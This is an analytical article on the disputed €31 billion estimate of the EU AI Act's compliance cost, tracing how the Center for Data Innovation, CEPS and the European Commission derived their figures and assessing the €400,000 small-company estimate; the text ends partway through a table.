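# The €31 billion estimate of the EU AI Act's cost and the replies to it

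## Which official cost estimates did the dispute start from?

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. By late July, the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), a think tank, had published a paper on the Act's cost by its analyst Benjamin Mueller. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The €31 billion figure soon made headlines. On 24 September, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, published a reply. CEPS (2021) traced CDI's numbers to a study that CEPS itself had done for the Commission, and disputed how CDI had used them.

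The dispute started from two official documents that are easily confused. One is the supporting study by CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The other is the Commission's own impact assessment, which accompanied the proposal. The impact assessment draws on the study but gives far lower costs, about €6,000–7,000 per AI system, compared with €29,277 in the study for a system of the same size. The study's figure is more than four times as high, so it matters a good deal which document a critic uses. In the copy of *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), CDI describes its estimate as built on the impact assessment and "further analyses".

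CDI is an affiliate of ITIF, a think tank in Washington. Some of CDI's critics in 2021 treated it as a mouthpiece for large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up the biographies of CDI's board members. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a paper by Haataja and Bryson mostly about the Commission's own analysis, called CDI a "high-profile US lobbyist". A board list is weak evidence of who paid for a report and no evidence of whether its arithmetic is right. CEPS also had a stake in the dispute, because it was defending its own study, which the Commission had paid for.

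### What the draft Act covered, and when it applies

The draft Act sorted AI by risk. It banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could be sold only if they met the Act's main requirements. They included AI components of products already covered by safety law, such as toys and medical devices, and stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring people or detecting exam fraud. The draft placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the company that uses it.

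For the remaining systems, the draft only required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes. Companies could also sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put high-risk systems at 5% to 15% of all AI applications and stated that businesses with other systems "would not have to incur any costs". Most of the argument over the total is about this restriction of costs to high-risk systems.

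The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements therefore still do not apply, and the 2021 figures remain forecasts that cannot yet be checked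 against a full record of actual spending.

### How the supporting study priced one system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method for measuring administrative burdens that nearly all EU governments have adopted. The analyst breaks a legal duty into tasks, looks up how many minutes each task takes a normally efficient firm, and multiplies that time by an hourly wage. The study took the minutes from a German government table that grades tasks by difficulty, and used a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

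The legal text was not yet final, so the team priced the five requirements in the Commission's White Paper of 2020. To the staff time they added purchases and fractions of a salary:

| Requirement | Minutes of staff time | Cost of that time | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 (5% of a data officer) | €4,390 |
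| Provision of information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 (10% of a data scientist, plus software) | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 (5% of a data scientist, plus security testing) | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The €29,277 is the yearly compliance cost for one "AI unit", or 17.22% of the €170,000 it costs to develop this reference system. Renda and colleagues converted the €170,000 from $200,000, the middle of a price range they found on commercial developers' websites. They regard the exact value as secondary because they wanted their experts to judge compliance cost as a share of development cost.

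A unit is an amount of spending and need not match a single product. In the study's example, one developer sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each, another builds a custom system for €190,000, and a third builds an advanced one for €340,000. Total spending is €680,000, which makes four units, although only three systems go through compliance. The advanced system counts as two units, on the reasoning that complex AI costs more to check.

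This simplifies the calculation because compliance becomes a fixed percentage of whatever Europe spends on AI. The method is less convincing for cheap systems. It puts the compliance cost of a €20,000 system at about €3,400, but many of the tasks in the table, such as reading the rules and writing the instructions for use, take much the same time whatever the system cost. The Commission later described most of these tasks as fixed costs that recur with every new application.

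### From one system to the whole economy

To estimate the total cost, the team divided forecast AI investment by €170,000 to get the number of units, then multiplied by the cost per unit, €29,277. They used two market forecasts. The lower dated from before the pandemic, and the higher, which they thought more likely, from after it. They assumed that the EU accounts for 22% of world spending, which is its share of the market for AI software. That gave EU investment of €31.7 billion or €66.3 billion in 2025. If the law covered all AI and no company was already doing any of the required work, the total cost would be €5.5 billion under the lower forecast and €11.4 billion, for about 390,000 units, under the higher.

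Renda and colleagues call €29,277 an annual cost, but the projection counts it only for units in the year companies buy them. A system bought in 2023 and still running in 2025 adds nothing to the 2025 total. Counting the cost only in the year of purchase is reasonable for reading the rules, but not for human oversight, which continues as long as the system does.

The team next applied a business-as-usual discount to allow for work that companies would do without a law. They had no direct measure of this, so they used each sector's data intensity as a proxy. They assumed that the IT sector could avoid half of the cost, the maximum for any sector, and scaled the other sectors against it. Transport has roughly a ninth of IT's data intensity, so its saving began at 5.6%. They then let the other sectors catch up over time, at a speed they also assumed. The average discount starts at 9% in 2020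 and is still just under 10% in 2022, when they expected the rules to take effect. It reaches 36% only in 2025, when the cost of a unit falls to €18,629, or 11% of its value.

Finally, the team assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. They acknowledged that the actual proportion was unknown and would depend on the legal definition. This step cuts the total far more than the discount does. With it, the estimate for the EU in 2025 falls to between €347 million and €726 million. (The range in the study's summary, €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, is for the whole world.)

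Companies must also prove that they comply, through a conformity assessment. Renda and colleagues estimated that having a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to certify, examine a product would cost €16,800 if the product already goes through such a check for other reasons and €23,000 if it does not. They assumed that every high-risk unit would be examined this way and that 70% would qualify for the lower price. On the higher market forecast, this adds €727 million in 2025, which doubles the EU total to €1.45 billion. That total excludes the much more expensive alternative of building a quality management system, which is the source of CDI's €400,000 figure for a small firm.

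### How well the numbers were tested

The team took its estimates to two workshops, one with companies and one with accreditation and standards bodies. It followed up with a questionnaire and interviews, and compared the results with the cost of certifying laptops, lifts and IT security products. Most of the experts at an October workshop considered €32 an hour too low for AI specialists. The team kept the rate, replying that the critics worked in richer economies and that an EU average was the fair reference point. Labour at that rate makes up about four-fifths of the €29,277, so a 50% higher wage would raise the cost of a unit to about €41,000.

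The experts at the workshop also declined to endorse an average of €10,000 for product testing. No common procedures for testing AI existed, and they expected higher costs, at least in the early years. According to the interviews about medical devices, notified bodies seldom if ever examine individual products that contain software, because exhaustive testing is close to impossible and they fear liability for missed defects. Yet the €1.45 billion figure depends on every high-risk unit being examined this way.

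Renda and colleagues left several costs out of their estimate. They excluded external legal advice and consultancy, arguing that these vary too much with a company's size and preferences, although a representative of start-ups had told them that small firms buy more of both. They did not estimate the cost of delay while a product waits for its certificate, which they called "a major opportunity cost". They also left out the one-off cost of adjusting to the law across the economy, because the requirements and test procedures were still too vague. Including these costs would raise the total. But some companies told the team that they might avoid regulated products, which would lower compliance costs but mean that some products never appear. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* also criticises the study for covering only compliance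 costs and so missing wider effects, such as higher prices for consumers or changes in their trust.

### How the Commission reached lower figures

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) credits its estimates to the cost chapter of the study. The results are nonetheless quite different:

| | Supporting study | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data, documentation and information, per system | €10,780 before discount | €6,000–7,000 after discount |
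| Robustness and accuracy, per system | €10,733 before discount | nothing for companies that follow standard practice |
| Human oversight, per system | €7,764 before discount | €5,000–8,000 a year, at the user's expense |
| Outside verification, per system | €16,800–23,000 | €3,000–7,500 |
| High-risk share of AI | 10% | 5–15% |
| EU compliance cost in 2025 | €347–726 million | €100–500 million |
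| EU verification cost in 2025 | €727 million (higher forecast) | about €100 million |

The largest cut is to the robustness and accuracy item. The Commission reasoned that any supplier has to make sure its product works even without the law, so only companies with poor practice would face a new expense. This is reasonable for accuracy, but it less obviously applies to the €5,000 of outside security testing that makes up almost half of the item.

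The Commission left the cost of the robustness requirement out because companies already meet it, then took about a third off the cost of the remaining three requirements to account for business as usual. The study's 36% discount was an average over all five requirements. If robustness is wholly business as usual, the average saving on the other four should be smaller than 36%, so the Commission seems to have counted part of the saving twice.

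Officials treated human oversight as an operating cost of the user and left it out of the aggregate, according to a note under their summary table. On the higher market forecast, with 10% of systems high-risk, there would be about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025. If all of them needed such oversight, at €5,000–8,000 each, it would cost roughly €200–310 million a year, which is comparable to the published total.

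To estimate the aggregate cost, the Commission put compliance at 4–5% of a system's development cost (€6,000–7,000 is 3.5–4.1% of €170,000), applied this to €65 billion of investment to get about €3 billion, and took 5–15% of the result. It called its estimate a "theoretical maximum" because the method assumes companies have none of the necessary measures in place. It also expected makers of high-risk systems to take more than average care anyway. But the figure excludes oversight, and the study omits legal fees and delays, so the full cost could be higher.

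The Commission had a better case on verification. Under the draft Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems would need only an internal check by the provider. Outside assessment would be required for AI in products that already undergo it, and for remote biometric identification in public places unless the provider followed harmonised standards. Officials estimated that 5% of AI applications would need outside assessment. The price they used, €3,000–7,500, matches the fee for a notified body's review of a product's documents in the study's costing of the quality management route. They left out the audit of the management system, which they put at €1,000–2,000 a day, because they assumed that the companies concerned would already have such a system.

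### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, raised doubts about these costs well before CDI wrote about them. It rejected a first draft on 16 December 2020. Both of its opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). Some of the Board's complaints about the draft concerned the policy options and the overlap with planned liability rules. On costs, it found that the draft did not show clearly how large they were for the regulated systems, or whether fixed costs "could create prohibitive barriers for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). It told the department responsible to analyse the effect of high costs on the make-up of the market, and to consider the risk that developers would build some high-risk systems outside Europe.

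The department resubmitted the paper on 23 February 2021, and this time the Board approved it, with a reservation about the costs. The Board wrote that the new draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels and does not present their sources". It asked the department to explain in the annex where and why the figures differed from the supporting study, and to say more about whether support measures would offset the fixed costs for small firms and new entrants. The draft's cost table, which the Board attached to its opinion, lists amounts per system of €6,000–7,000 for compliance, €5,000–8,000 for the recurring cost and €3,000–7,500 for verification. These amounts are the same as in the version that the Commission published in April.

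The final text does say more about small companies. The Commission conceded that the Act would in principle affect them more than large ones, because they have fewer products and customers over which to spread the cost and less money to absorb it. It cited free advice, access to testing facilities and lower certification fees as offsetting benefits, but could not determine their value accurately. It stated that the requirements would not create a barrier to market entry for small firms, but on the following page it left open whether the extra cost might keep some of them out of certain high-risk markets.

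## Would the AI Act have cost the EU economy €31 billion?

In CDI's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller claimed that the draft Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. He also claimed that it would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and classify more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk. The €31 billion covers only compliance. Mueller thought the true cost would be higher because the estimate leaves out lower productivity growth and the departure of start-up founders.

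The €31 billion estimate is much too high by the supporting study's own figures, because it applies the cost of a high-risk system to all AI. The size of the overestimate depends on the share of AI that is high-risk, and the Commission had little evidence on that share.

### How CDI probably reached the total

Under the higher market forecast in the supporting study, EU spending on AI would grow from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, a total of €182.0 billion over the five years. The study puts compliance at 17% of a system's development cost, and 17% of €182.0 billion is €30.9 billion. Renda and colleagues also project the yearly cost of a law that covers all AI, without deducting the cost of work that companies already do. Those figures add up to €31.3 billion for 2021–2025, slightly more because they use the unrounded 17.22%.

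This is a reconstruction, but CDI's critics arrived at the same one. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) quotes "an additional 17% of overhead on all AI spending" from page 7 of Mueller's paper and infers that he "probably" multiplied the 17% by the upper forecast. A Commission official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that CDI had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment when it should have used only investment in high-risk AI.

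The €10.9 billion fits less well. The study projects €11.4 billion for 2025, and a flat 17% gives €11.3 billion. Mueller may have estimated the market's growth between the forecast years differently, but the gap is under 5% and makes little difference to the argument. Tech Monitor took the €10.9 billion to be the investment that Europe would lose, although the press release clearly presents it as a yearly compliance cost.

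CDI's use of the higher forecast was reasonable, since Renda and colleagues considered it more likely. The lower one would have given €13.6 billion. Mueller also had some excuse for applying 17% to everything, because the conclusion of their study begins by putting the total compliance cost at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", with no mention of high-risk systems. But the next sentence gives the EU's cost in 2022 as €131–345 million and specifies that this is for a law covering 10% of AI.

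CDI also wrongly attributed the 17% to the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS found that the page numbers CDI cited do not exist in that document and belong to the supporting study. The Commission's own rate was 4–5% of development cost. Applying that rate to all AI spending in 2021–2025 would have produced a total of about €7–9 billion.

### What the critics' corrections do to the figure

CEPS had two main objections to the total. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of AI, and many companies already do part of the work counted in the 17% cost figure. The Commission made the same two points to Tech Monitor.

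The study's tables make it possible to apply each correction separately. All the totals below use the higher forecast unless the table states otherwise.

| What the calculation covers | Total for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI, no business-as-usual discount | €31.3 billion |
| All AI, with the discount | €24.2 billion |
| 10% of AI, no discount | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of AI, with the discount | €2.4 billion (€1.0 billion on the lower forecast) |
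| 10% of AI, with the discount, plus conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

Restricting the estimate to high-risk systems lowers it by nine-tenths, while the discount lowers it by less than a quarter. Renda and colleagues had only a rough basis for the discount, but without it the €2.4 billion estimate would rise by just €0.7 billion.

Mueller responded to the discount by telling Tech Monitor that if companies already did this work, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to the good will of companies. The law could still be needed, because the discount is an average over companies that do much of the work and others that do little. Even at its highest, in 2025, the discount leaves almost two-thirds of the cost as new expense.

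CDI also counted costs in years when the law could not have applied. Tech Monitor reported in July 2021 that the Act was unlikely to pass before 2023, yet €6.5 billion of the €31.3 billion falls in 2021 and 2022. The high-risk duties did not apply in 2021–2025, so the Act required no spending on them in that period, though some companies will have paid to prepare. The eventual cost will not necessarily be lower, because a five-year count starting in December 2027, when the duties begin, would probably start from a much larger AI market.

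### How much AI is high-risk?

Mueller's main defence was that the Commission had underestimated the high-risk share. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* quotes him as saying that the debate depends on this share. He told Tech Monitor that the 10% figure was arbitrary and that sectors designated high-risk produce up to 35% of the European economy's value added. The draft also allowed regulators to extend the list of high-risk uses.

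His 35% is a share of sectors. CEPS quotes the list: education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work, and critical infrastructure, which together account for €3.4 trillion of economic activity. But the draft Act listed particular high-risk uses of AI within such sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gains access to a school, but a university could use AI to schedule lectures without any of the high-risk duties. The sector method can also miss uses that the draft covered. CDI's list leaves out manufacturing, although the draft covered AI safety components in products such as machinery and toys.

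Even if the 35% were right, it would not support the €31 billion estimate, which requires 100%. At 35%, compliance without any discount would cost €11.0 billion.

Mueller also said that his figure took account of quality management systems, according to ITIF. That is true of his €400,000 for a small company, but the €31 billion can include almost none of their cost. The study's 17% excludes them, and 17% of all AI spending is already €30.9 billion. If Mueller rounded down from just under €31.5 billion, that would leave up to €0.6 billion, enough for about 1,400 companies at €400,000 each. Commission staff told the same reporter that they had left these systems out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI already have one, and that including the cost would be "misleading".

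In December 2021 CDI offered another defence. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the draft's definition of AI covered most software because it included "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and ordinary statistical methods. Their example was a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro would count as AI, and it would be high-risk because it helps to decide who gets a place.

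The school example is a fair reading of the draft. Another of their examples, a search tool that helps a bank's staff answer customers' calls, is weaker. They repeat the mistake about sectors by classing the tool as high-risk because it "relates to access to financial services", when the relevant part of the draft covered systems that assess creditworthiness.

A wide definition of AI would certainly raise the cost, because it could cover software that AI market forecasts leave out, such as spreadsheet macros. But to reach €31 billion with 10% of AI spending high-risk and compliance at 17%, companies would also have to spend about €160 billion over the five years on high-risk software outside the AI market, which is nearly as much as the forecast for all AI.

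Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also questioned the 10%. In his letter, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he asked the Parliament's own impact assessment unit for a substitute study. He asked whether the method behind the 10% was sound, and whether lawmakers should shorten the list of high-risk areas if the true share was larger. He was right that the number had little basis. But his alternative was the same 35%, in almost the same words Mueller had used to Tech Monitor, so his letter is not independent support for it.

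Voss also objected to the wage of €32 an hour that the study used. A higher wage would raise the cost of compliance, but if 10% of AI is high-risk, the wage would have to be about €380 an hour for compliance alone to cost €31 billion.

Later and better evidence suggests that 10% was too low for the high-risk share. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified a sample of companies' AI systems under the drafts then in negotiation. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

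After the Act had become law, a sister organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, examined 628 German AI start-ups for *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*. Of the 559 it could classify, 142, or 25.4%, were high-risk. If all 69 unclear cases were high-risk as well, the share would be 34%. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, so a company with one high-risk product and four harmless ones counts as high-risk. This makes the high-risk share larger for companies than for systems.

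Neither sample covers all of Europe or measures the share of spending, which the calculation requires. They still make the Commission's range of 5–15% look optimistic. CEPS had accepted in its reply that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% figure.

### What share would produce €31 billion?

Compliance costs alone would reach €31 billion only if practically all AI were high-risk. Including conformity assessment lowers that share. At the study's prices, and with 70% of systems qualifying for the cheaper examination, assessment adds an average of €18,660 to the €29,277 compliance cost of each AI unit. If every unit needed both, the five-year cost would be €51.3 billion, so about 60% of AI spending would have to be high-risk to produce €31 billion, or 70% with the business-as-usual discount. Both percentages favour CDI's estimate, because under the draft most stand-alone high-risk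 systems would not have needed an outside examination.

The study's projection omits costs that recur after the year of purchase, and adding them helps CDI's case. The clearest example is the €12,800 a year for part of the salaries of data officers and data scientists. If every system bought from 2021 onwards stayed in use until the end of 2025, these salaries would add €18.0 billion for all AI, or €1.8 billion for 10% of it. The share of AI needed to reach €31 billion would then fall to about 45%.

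The table combines these costs with the various estimates of the high-risk share. It uses the higher forecast and no discount.

| High-risk share of AI spending | Compliance only | Plus conformity assessment | Plus recurring salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (supporting study) | €3.1 billion | €5.1 billion | €6.9 billion |
| 18% (appliedAI, lowest) | €5.6 billion | €9.2 billion | €12.5 billion |
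| 25% (start-ups) | €7.8 billion | €12.8 billion | €17.3 billion |
| 35% (Mueller) | €11.0 billion | €18.0 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 58% (appliedAI, highest) | €18.2 billion | €29.8 billion | €40.2 billion |

A cost of €31 billion is possible, but only under an extreme combination of assumptions. Even if every system that appliedAI found unclear were high-risk, and every high-risk system needed an outside examination, the total would be €29.8 billion. With recurring salaries added, a high-risk share of about 45% would be enough to reach €31 billion, but that is still well above Mueller's own 35%.

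If the whole €29,277 recurred each year, the necessary share would drop to 34%, just below Mueller's 35%. He did not make this argument, and it would be hard to defend because much of the money pays for reading the rules, gathering data and writing documents, which a company does mainly once. The market forecasts also cover all customer spending in a year, so they may already include renewed licences for older systems.

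### Would AI investment fall by a fifth?

CDI's other headline claim, that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%, does not follow from a 17% compliance cost. The 17% is an increase in the price of a system. How much less companies would buy depends on how strongly they react to prices, which the supporting study does not estimate.

Suppose a company has a fixed AI budget that must now also cover compliance. If every €100 of development requires €17 of compliance, the company can afford about 15% less AI than before, but its total spending does not change. For companies to buy 20% less AI, demand would have to be more sensitive to price, falling by about 1.2% for each 1% rise. Demand may be that sensitive, but the assumption needs evidence.

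The larger problem is again that CDI applied the cost to all AI. If 10% of investment is high-risk and that part falls by a fifth, total investment falls by 2%. With a high-risk share of 35%, it falls by 7%. Some of the money might also move to uses of AI that the Act doesn't regulate, making the overall fall smaller. The two headline figures also do not fit together well, because the €31 billion estimate assumes that investment grows as forecast. If companies bought a fifth less AI throughout, they would have a fifth less to make compliant, and the cost would be about €25 billion.

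The Commission told Tech Monitor that CDI had ignored the possibility that greater legal certainty and public trust would lead companies to invest more. Mueller answered that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups. He made a better point with Barczentewicz, writing that the supporting study counts only the costs to existing businesses and misses the new companies and products that the rules would prevent. Some companies had indeed told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated AI. This loss could be larger than the compliance costs, but nobody in the dispute estimated either the loss or the possible gain in investment.

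### Later estimates and the return of the €31 billion

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, gives a later, lower estimate from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that was campaigning to loosen the AI Act. The association estimates that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Over five years that would be €16.5 billion, about half of CDI's total. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the yearly cost of the EU's cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion, about 18 times that of the AI Act.

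The €3.3 billion figure may come from a misreading. It matches the supporting study's upper estimate for 2025, which assumes that 10% of AI is high-risk, but that estimate is for the whole world, and the EU figure is €726 million. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the association, cites one of its own briefs for the number, so the match could be a coincidence.

The "€31bn" in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article is very probably CDI's total, now nearly five years old. The number appears only in the headline, without a source. None of the article's four references is to CDI, and the other amounts in the article do not add up to €31 billion. But Bonefeld-Dahl writes that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits, and both figures appeared in CDI's 2021 press release.

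The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that its package of changes to digital law could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package covers AI, cybersecurity and data rules together, so the €5 billion cannot serve as an estimate of the AI Act's cost.

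## Would a small company have paid €400,000?

CDI also estimated the cost for a single company. In the press release, Mueller said a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk AI product, or about 40% of its profits. That percentage implies a profit of €1 million a year, a margin of 10%. At a margin of 5%, the same cost would take 80% of a year's profit, and at 20% it would take a fifth.

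The €400,000 figure is much better supported than the €31 billion estimate. It matches the supporting study's upper estimate of the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (QMS). Most small providers would probably have paid less, mainly because the study's estimate includes outside audits that the draft Act did not require for most stand-alone systems.

### Where the €400,000 comes from

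A quality management system (QMS) is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The draft Act required every provider of a high-risk system to have one. Renda and colleagues took their estimate of the cost from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device in the EU. They then showed his numbers to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded considered them the most realistic estimates.

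| Cost for a company with 100 employees and one product | No QMS yet | QMS in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Writing up the QMS for the auditors | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside audits of the QMS and the security system | €65,100–97,650 | €65,100–97,650 |
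| Outside review of the product's documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total at the start** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| Yearly oversight by one employee | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| **Total in the first year** | **€264,400–401,450** | **€189,150–246,200** |

The two column headings are swapped in the study's version of this table, so a company appears to pay more if it already has a QMS. The accompanying text shows the intended order.

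Some of these items are questionable. Renda and colleagues included €62,550 for an information security system and its audit because they expected such systems to become best practice, and they thought the cost would be lower for products that process no personal data. But they priced the oversight job at the disputed €32 an hour. At a wage 50% higher, it would cost €93,600 a year.

CDI presented its €400,000 as the total cost of compliance, but the €401,450 also excludes the €29,277 for meeting the Act's main requirements. Adding it gives about €431,000, though this counts some of the work on documents twice, so the true sum is a little lower.

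### What CEPS got right and wrong

CEPS objected that the study's numbers were "actually different" from CDI's. It cited the study's figures of €193,000–330,000 to set up a QMS and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and suggested in a footnote that CDI had probably just added the two upper figures. But the study adds them too, giving €264,400–401,450 as the cost for a 100-person company to set up and maintain a QMS and have one product examined. Mueller's "up to €400,000" is a fair rounding of the upper end, and CEPS was wrong to present it as different from the study's figures.

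CEPS was right that this is the cost of starting from nothing. From the second year, the company in Mueller's example would pay €71,400 a year, or 7% of its profit. Over five years, the upper estimate averages €137,000 a year, or 14%. Each further product would cost much less, about €13,000–37,500 for documentation and outside review, because the company would already have the QMS.

CEPS also pointed out that a company with a QMS would not face the full cost, but it did not say what such a company would pay. In the study, the initial cost for such a company is €117,750–174,800, mostly for outside audits and the security system, with very little for upgrading the QMS. The yearly cost is less certain because the study is inconsistent. Renda and colleagues write that a company with a QMS would employ someone to oversee it anyway, yet they still include €62,400 for the job in their table. Without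 that item, the company's first-year total falls to €126,750–183,800.

CEPS's last objection was that only providers need a quality management system (QMS). Mueller's press release applies the €400,000 to a typical small or medium-sized company that "deploys" a high-risk system, which is wrong for most deployers. A company that buys a finished hiring tool would pay some of the provider's costs through the price, but it would not have to build a QMS.

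But some companies that use AI are also providers. *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, quotes the draft's definition of a provider, which includes a company that has a system developed to put into service under its own name. A recruitment agency that commissions its own tool for ranking applicants could therefore need a QMS even if it never sells the tool. The definition in the current law is similar, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

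### The cost for smaller companies

Mueller probably also combined a medium-sized company's costs with a small company's turnover. The EU defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The company in his example has a turnover of €10 million, but the €401,450 cost is for a company with 100 employees.

Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost for companies with fewer than 100 employees. They assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed and the other half rises in proportion to staff, but that the yearly audit and the oversight job are fully fixed. For a company with 50 employees and one product, this gives a first-year cost of €216,000–319,000 if the company has no quality management system and €159,000–202,000 if it has one. A cost of €319,000 would be 32% of the profit in Mueller's example.

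The same formula gives about €177,000–252,000 for a company with ten employees and no QMS. The total is lower than for a company with 100 employees, but the cost per employee is higher, at €17,700–25,200 compared with €2,600–4,000. The equal split between fixed and variable costs is only an assumption, and a ten-person company might not need a full-time employee for oversight. Still, much of the cost is very plausibly fixed, which supports Mueller's concern about small companies better than the €400,000 figure does.

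### Who would need an outside audit?

Renda and colleagues finished the study before the Act's rules on conformity assessment were public, so they modelled the rules on the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under that law, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, reviews the documents for each product and returns every year. The draft AI Act was less demanding, since it let most providers of stand-alone systems check their own compliance.

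The final law keeps this approach. Among the stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, notified bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, which must also cover the QMS. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. Manufacturers that add high-risk AI keep that option only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements.

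A company making medical software, like the one Cobbaert described, may therefore still have to pay for outside audits. A company selling software that marks exams would not. Removing the outside audits and reviews from the study's figures gives the following first-year costs:

| Company with one high-risk product | With outside audits | With an internal check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 employees, no QMS | €264,000–401,000 | €187,000–287,000 |
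| 100 employees, QMS in place | €189,000–246,000 | €112,000–132,000 |
| 50 employees, no QMS | €216,000–319,000 | €156,000–231,000 |
| 50 employees, QMS in place | €159,000–202,000 | €99,000–114,000 |

The figures for internal checks are slightly too low because they leave out the time a company's staff would spend on the checking. Some small companies might also choose to pay for an outside assessment, since Renda and colleagues found that small companies tend to value the credibility it brings. But for companies with a QMS, the figures in both columns include the disputed €62,400 for oversight. Without that amount, a 100-person company doing its own check would pay only about €50,000–70,000.

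With an internal check, the cost for a 50-person company with no quality management system would be 16–23% of the profit in Mueller's example. This is about half of what he claimed, but still a large expense for one product.

### Why the Commission left the QMS out

ITIF reported that the Commission's reason was that most companies making AI already have a quality management system (QMS). This is a reasonable assumption for established manufacturers of regulated products. Experts on medical devices told Renda and colleagues that most established companies in their industry had a QMS. The assumption is much less convincing for small software companies. Renda and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies were less likely to have a QMS, and that many software-only companies had to certify one for the first time under the new medical device rules. Companies selling hiring or exam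 software have usually had even less reason to build one, because no comparable product law applied to them.

Renda and colleagues warned that the initial expense could keep new companies out of lightly regulated industries and weaken competition. But if the law covered only high-risk AI, they thought its effect on the survival of SMEs would probably be moderate. The Commission could have estimated how many small providers lacked a QMS and counted the cost for those. Instead it left the cost out, and so in effect assumed that every small provider already had one.

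Haataja and Bryson, who examined costs for individual organisations and left the wider economy for later, noted that the Commission had excluded some of the study's cost categories and that CDI had apparently missed this. The mistake is especially clear in the €400,000 figure. According to the passage CEPS quotes, CDI based it on "the EU's own impact assessment", which had deliberately left out most of that cost.

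### A model of a 150-person company

The consultancy Intellera made a separate estimate in 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation. Pellegrino and colleagues modelled an AI provider with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and about €3.4 million in spending on research and development (R&D). They calculated its costs in four ways:

| Method | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The study's rate applied to all revenue | about €4 million | 17.3% |
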